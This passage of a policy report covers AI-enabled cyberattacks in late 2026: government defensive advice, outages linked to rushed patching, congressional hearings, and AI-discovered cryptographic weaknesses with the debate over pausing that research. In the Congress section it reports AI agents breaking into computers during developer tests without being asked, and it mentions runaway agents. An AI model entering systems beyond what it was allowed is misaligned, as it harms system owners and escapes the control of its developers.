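CISA's alert of 30 November says that the frameworks use the same methods and target the same flaws as before. What changes is the speed, the number of organisations that attackers can target and the number of ways in that they can try. Most of CISA's advice is therefore familiar:

- **Give attackers less to reach.** Take systems off the public internet where possible and fix the most dangerous flaws first, using the method in Directive 26-04. Use sign-in methods that a fake website can't defeat, limit what each account can do, and divide the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest.
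- **Notice attacks sooner.** Keep activity records on a separate, protected system. Watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing connections.
- **Prepare the response.** Rehearse for an attack by AI agents, choose people who can act without waiting for permission, and practise saving evidence.

The last group matters more as attacks get faster. Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to having powerful accounts on its cloud systems in less than three hours. If a night-shift technician has to wake three managers for approval before disconnecting a server, the attacker may finish first. CISA recommends that organisations approve and test such steps in advance.

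According to Constantin, the FBI also wants organisations to contain attacks automatically but have a person approve payments. This is sensible because a bank can usually delay a suspicious transfer for a few minutes, whereas the same delay in containing an attack may let the attacker reach another machine. But automatic containment can also go wrong, so a hospital might let software disconnect an office laptop immediately but require a nurse or engineer to confirm before it disconnects equipment that patients depend on.

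Canada's cyber security centre contributed to CISA's alert and published its own. The British centre titled its alert *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. CyberScoop reported that the British centre believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Attackers may not always have relied on known weaknesses. Amazon said that Chinese hackers appeared to have used another framework, Cairn, to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia, according to Greig's December article. Limiting accounts and dividing networks would still have helped, because these measures reduce the damage after an attacker gets in, whatever flaw the attacker used.

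### Hurried repairs and the November outages

In mid-November, Microsoft products failed around the world, American aviation officials stopped flights nationwide, and the banking system and the NSA had faults. Many people suspected an attack. But at a House hearing on 18 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there was no sign that a foreign attacker had organised the failures. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that the FBI had found no malicious activity behind them either.

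Officials instead blamed a mixture of new AI capabilities, old equipment, and more patches and upgrades. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) describes growing agreement that a rush to repair flaws found by AI had probably contributed to the failures. It's unclear how many came from hurried patches, because officials listed several causes together. But hurried patching is a plausible cause, since even Intel's long-prepared updates for Spectre and Meltdown caused some failures.

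Former security officials also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Three-day deadlines leave little time for testing. The August letter had recommended other protections for systems that organisations can't patch without disrupting essential services. For example, a power company might block outside access to a vulnerable machine while it tests the patch.

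Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said the administration would ask companies to share more information about large patches before releasing them. Advance notice could help airlines and banks schedule the updates and have staff ready if something fails, but it could also help attackers if it leaked. Companies could reduce that risk by giving the date and the affected products without describing the flaw, much as Google's Project Zero already does.

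### What each group had done by December

Ordinary organisations are the hardest group to judge, because nobody collects the figures the signatories suggested. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Congress on 2 December that awareness of AI-based defence was growing but too few organisations had adopted it. His company sells such products, though CISA's alert also suggests that many organisations still had more basic work to do. Civilian federal agencies did not have to meet Directive 26-04's deadlines until 7 December.

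Security and technology companies did well at sharing threat information. On 6 November, a week before the FBI's first alert about ARTEX, Microsoft publicly warned that criminals were using the tool against financial companies. Google and Amazon also published findings on agentic frameworks. Practical help was harder to get. Greig cites a Reuters report that overwhelmed response firms were turning victims away, and a small hospital may struggle to compete with a large bank for these firms' time.

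Governments' warnings were useful but late. The FBI's alert of 13 November dated malicious use of ARTEX to at least August, and CISA's guidance followed 17 days after the alert. The FBI may have learned of the August cases only later, or warned some organisations privately. But its September cyber strategy had listed sharing threat information "with urgency" as an objective, and because a break-in can take three hours, a public warning three months after the first known misuse is slow.

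According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), the FBI promoted a six-step approach called Countershift on 1 December, intended partly to make reporting easier. Governments had done less about the letter's more expensive requests. Trump's June order provided no new money for infrastructure operators. The FBI announced no arrests or charges in its December warning, so there was little sign yet that the attackers behind these campaigns were facing consequences.

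Frontier developers mainly expanded access to their models. OpenAI promised cheaper access to its Daybreak security models for public bodies, charities, open-source maintainers and infrastructure operators. It also offered a programme that lets companies have approved partners test their defences, and said it would keep publishing security tools. Anthropic opened its expanded access programme in October. The best measure of these efforts would be how many small hospitals and water companies use the models and fix security weaknesses as a result.

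Restricting access also gives defenders less of an advantage than it did in the spring, which makes practical help more important. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman acknowledged that other companies had released open-weight models with hacking abilities since OpenAI began restricting access to its own.

### Leiserson's testimony to Congress

On 2 December, two House subcommittees held a hearing on AI-enabled attacks (announced in House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). The witnesses included Nick Leiserson, who runs the cybersecurity centre at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), he used three recent incidents and one technology outage to illustrate the problems defenders face, and asked Congress to "shore up our institutions". The outage is relevant because organisations need much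 the same help when a critical system fails, whether an attacker or a bad patch caused the failure.

White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Leiserson told the subcommittees about two weaknesses in coordination. The first is that the government doesn't hear about enough attacks. Until CIRCIA's reporting duties take effect, he said, private companies' incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way", so officials see only small parts of the problem. One company might tell its regulator, another the FBI and a third nobody, even if the same group attacked all three.

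The evidence on attacks is so poor partly because reporting isn't compulsory. If it were, CISA could compare one month with the next and notice sooner when a tool like ARTEX spreads. It would also need technical evidence from victims to learn how many attacks involved AI.

The second weakness is that many organisations lack the money and staff to respond to an attack. Leiserson said the government "needs to stand in" and support them. CISA would be the obvious agency to do this, but it is short of staff, as are the response firms.

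Lawmakers disagreed about what to do. Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones, and worried that a rule could take two or three years to develop and be outdated by then. His concern is reasonable for rules about particular AI models but weaker for incident reporting, because Congress has already passed CIRCIA and the government only has to finish the rule implementing it.

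Existing law may also fail to cover AI agents that break into computers during a developer's tests. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the main American hacking law requires intent to enter a computer without permission, and that in many of these cases nobody asked the agent to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the law can still hold developers responsible for careless decisions, since people design the test environments and start the tests. He wanted the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted mandatory testing and reporting instead. In November, two Democrats and a Republican had outlined the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would require developers to publish and follow safety plans and would fine those that broke the rules.

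### Can small organisations use familiar defences?

CISA and its British counterpart think that established security measures work against most AI-enabled attacks. Some security professionals say such measures also work against AI developers' own runaway agents. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), former CISA official Matt Hartman argues that developers can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. That is easier for a developer, which controls the agent, than for a hospital defending against someone else's agent.

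The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* warns that an attacker can search thousands of organisations for the same weakness and needs to find only one that hasn't fixed it, while defenders usually repair one device at a time. AI makes the attacker's search easier, but a water company with two technicians still has to decide when it can safely stop a pump. Commenting on the August letter, Strand similarly described many organisations as "understaffed, underfunded, and under attack".

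Both views can be right, because a measure can be effective and still be beyond the organisations that most need it. Two technicians can't install urgent patches within days and watch for intruders at night, because these tasks require continuous work. Removing a controller from the internet, or blocking an office computer's access to the pumps, takes some effort at the start and much less afterwards, and works just as well against a fast attacker.

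The Siemens case shows why small operators should probably start by taking their controllers off the public internet. The attackers were searching the internet for exposed controllers, and they would have had much more trouble finding one that was not connected to it. McFarlane put this step first on his list of basics that should come before spending public money on AI defences. But an operator may have connected a controller because one engineer looks after several distant sites. It would then need a safer way for that engineer to work, and someone to pay for it and install it.

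## December 2026: Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI

On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the *cryptography* in current use. Cryptography consists of mathematical methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it. These methods include encryption. An engineer who maintains pumps at several distant sites, for example, can connect to them safely only if encryption keeps everyone else out.

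Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do but apparently very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, a computer multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can read it. Nobody has proved that finding the primes is hard, but people trust RSA because experts have looked for a fast way to do it for decades without publishing one. A weakness in a method like this is a way to reverse the calculation with less work than people expected, though the savings may be too small to make an attack practical.

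### Why a mathematical weakness is harder to disclose

Coordinated disclosure depends on a maintainer who can write the fix. OpenSSL's maintainers repaired the June flaw by changing a few lines of code. If the mathematics behind RSA failed, the maintainers could add a different method to OpenSSL, but the makers of browsers, bank cards, cars and pump controllers would have to change their products too. Two machines can use a new method only when both support it, so a bank that switches early may still have to accept the old method from customers with old phones.

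Moving to newer cryptography takes years, while deadlines for software flaws run to weeks or months. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to finish the move, five years earlier than the previous deadline, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Google aims to finish in 2029. Some equipment can't support the newer cryptography, so its owners will have to replace it.

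Switching also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Suppose a hospital sends patient records over the internet in 2026, and a spy agency stores a copy that it can't read. If the agency learns to break the old encryption in 2030, it can read the records even if the hospital switched in 2028. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a press release in which the NSA warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose.

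Even a vague announcement can help an attacker. A mathematician may have a dozen ideas for attacking a cryptographic method without knowing whether any of them works. Learning which one succeeded could save years, and an AI model can explore a promising idea quickly. Published results also lead to new attacks. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), mentions that by the end of November there were attacks based on that result against some newer cryptography. CIRG is a new group of cryptographers who advise on how to disclose such findings.

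### How NIST sets and withdraws standards

NIST is the closest thing cryptography has to a maintainer. Federal agencies have to use its standards, and many companies choose to. For its most important standards, NIST invites researchers from around the world to propose methods and then publicly attack one another's proposals. In 2016 it began looking for *post-quantum* methods, which should resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones, and it published the first three standards in 2024.

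NIST reviews its cryptographic standards about every five years, or sooner if someone finds a weakness. To withdraw a method, it usually asks for public comments and then sets dates after which agencies may no longer use the method, but NIST can't change anyone's products.

NIST's withdrawal of SHA-1 shows how slow this process can be. SHA-1 is a formula for producing hashes, like those in Anthropic's ledger of flaws, and NIST adopted it in 1995. In 2005 three Chinese researchers published a way to produce two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. The method needed much less computation than expected, but still too much to carry out at the time. NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for most digital signatures by the end of 2010, and later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. In 2017 researchers from Google and a Dutch institute produced two different PDF files with the same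 SHA-1 hash. NIST now plans to end all use of SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning.

Researchers published each advance against SHA-1, so users had 12 years of warning before anyone demonstrated an attack. Users may get much less warning of a weakness that an AI model finds and a company keeps secret.

NIST also works with the NSA, which has some of the government's best cryptographers but whose work includes breaking foreign codes. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened one of NIST's standards. NIST responded in its *Cryptographic Standards Statement* that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard" and defended its public process. Some cryptographers have distrusted the NSA's advice ever since.

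### Attacks that researchers published in 2026

AI companies published several cryptographic attacks before the December warning. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often test versions with fewer rounds to measure the full version's safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without putting anyone's data at risk.

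The two attacks differ in how easily others can check them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovered the keys. The AES result is harder to confirm because it is a small saving in an attack that is still too large to run. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert still has to make sure the proof addresses the right question, so cryptography also needs triage, which few people can do.

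In September two people set public records for factoring RSA numbers, which means finding the two primes from their product. The previous record, from 2020, was a number of 829 bits (binary digits). According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and ran it on otherwise idle machines.

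The best publicly known factoring method for ordinary computers takes work roughly proportional to exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)), where N is the number being factored. The table uses this formula to compare key sizes. The results are approximate because the formula ignores differences in software and hardware.

| Size of number | Work, compared with 829 bits | Publicly factored |
|---|---|---|
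| 829 bits | 1 | 2020 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 | 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits | 7 | 19 September 2026 |
| 1024 bits | 200 | No |
| 2048 bits | 200 billion | No |

Breaking a 1024-bit key therefore takes about 30 times as much work as Weis's number did. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors in their data centres could now break such keys. This is plausible, since a large company or a government should be able to run 30 times the computation that one person ran on idle machines. Anyone who still relies on 1024-bit keys should replace them. The records don't put 2048-bit keys in similar danger, because breaking each one with this method would take about a billion times more work.

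Publishing the records did little harm. NIST had stopped allowing agencies to create signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013, so most important systems had already moved to longer ones. But old equipment may still use the short keys, and recordings of old internet traffic may be protected by them. Many websites once used a single RSA key to protect every visitor's connection, and someone who factors that key could read all the traffic they recorded under it.

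In November Anthropic tried a more cautious way of publishing. It had found a new attack on *lattice* cryptography, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, and gave the results to several cryptographers on 16 November. They published their assessment through CIRG on 30 November, the day Anthropic released the findings.

CIRG concluded that the attack was important in theory but posed no practical threat to the standards. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and would take far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less work. But the new attack suggests that making the keys larger in one particular way would add less security than experts had thought. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. CIRG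 recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a method quickly.

Even this careful process caused alarm. CIRG launched a website that listed 21 members and linked to a statement it hadn't yet published, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) describes how many people took this as a sign of disaster. She praised the group and argued that people should have waited for its findings. That is sensible advice, but CIRG could have made waiting easier by publishing the website and the statement together.

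### The weaknesses that remain secret

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics behind encryption. In a warning on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director acknowledged that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

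The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting a faster move, but that the NSA did not identify the affected methods. Otto's early report linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's lattice research. Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to that research and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

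On 3 December, NIST (2026) published a short statement that added little. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), it named no affected methods and didn't appear on NIST's home page. NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to switch faster, and promised earlier dates for phasing out older methods. Soghoian complained that the experts who knew more were bound to secrecy, so outsiders had to rely on hints and rumours. Some tried to work out the secret from the list of methods that the NSA told operators to remove, so practical advice can reveal part of what the government wants to hide.

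Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and break important systems. The November outages make this a reasonable concern. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended a "measured approach" for most users, but wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster. A small water company can start by listing the equipment that uses older cryptography and asking its suppliers when they will replace it.

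The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on people familiar with the matter. The agency also reportedly wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency probably did ask for some limits, since two news organisations reported it, but the exact terms are uncertain.

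On 5 December the two companies published a joint statement, which appears on the website of Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also described several precautions:

- They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
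- They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They are adding safeguards to the models they sell and those they use internally, so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They did not promise to pause the research or limit it to a small team, and they did not mention the NSA's reported request. They set no date for publishing the weaknesses and did not say whether both had found the same ones.

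Without dates, outsiders can't check how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses or how long the government waited before warning the public. Anthropic could partly solve this problem by publishing a hash of its findings now, as it does for software flaws. It could then prove later what it knew in December 2026 without revealing them today.

### Should the companies pause?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, supports secrecy while defenders prepare but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cryptographic method only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same ones. Goldwasser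 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on its success.

The best argument for a pause is that defenders already know they need to replace the older methods. A more efficient attack on those methods would not help them do it much faster, but it would give a thief something more valuable to steal. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. If someone stole a practical attack, no patch could protect messages they had already recorded. Pausing would leave less to steal during the years when many systems still use the old methods.

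Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports Goldwasser's view that others will do the same. In October, Chinese open-weight models were only about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. If they are similarly close in mathematics, a pause by two American companies might provide months of extra time, but replacing the old methods will take years. Those months could still help an organisation that has nearly finished switching.

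A pause on all cryptography research would have a more serious drawback, because it would also stop the companies from testing the new methods. If those methods have a serious weakness, it would be much better to find it before everyone has switched to them. CIRG has asked AI companies to test more systems and to report which ones resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them. The companies could stop improving attacks on methods that defenders are already replacing and continue testing the replacements. This would keep most of the benefit of the research while reducing the most dangerous part, although a technique that works on a new method may also work on an old one.

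The choice of supervisor also matters, because if a small team had to coordinate closely with the NSA, the agency would learn about new weaknesses before almost anyone else and could use them for spying. Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Companies could reduce this risk by also giving their findings to NIST and to independent cryptographers, as Anthropic did with its lattice research. More people would then know about the weaknesses before the public did, but the NSA would no longer have the main say in when to disclose them.
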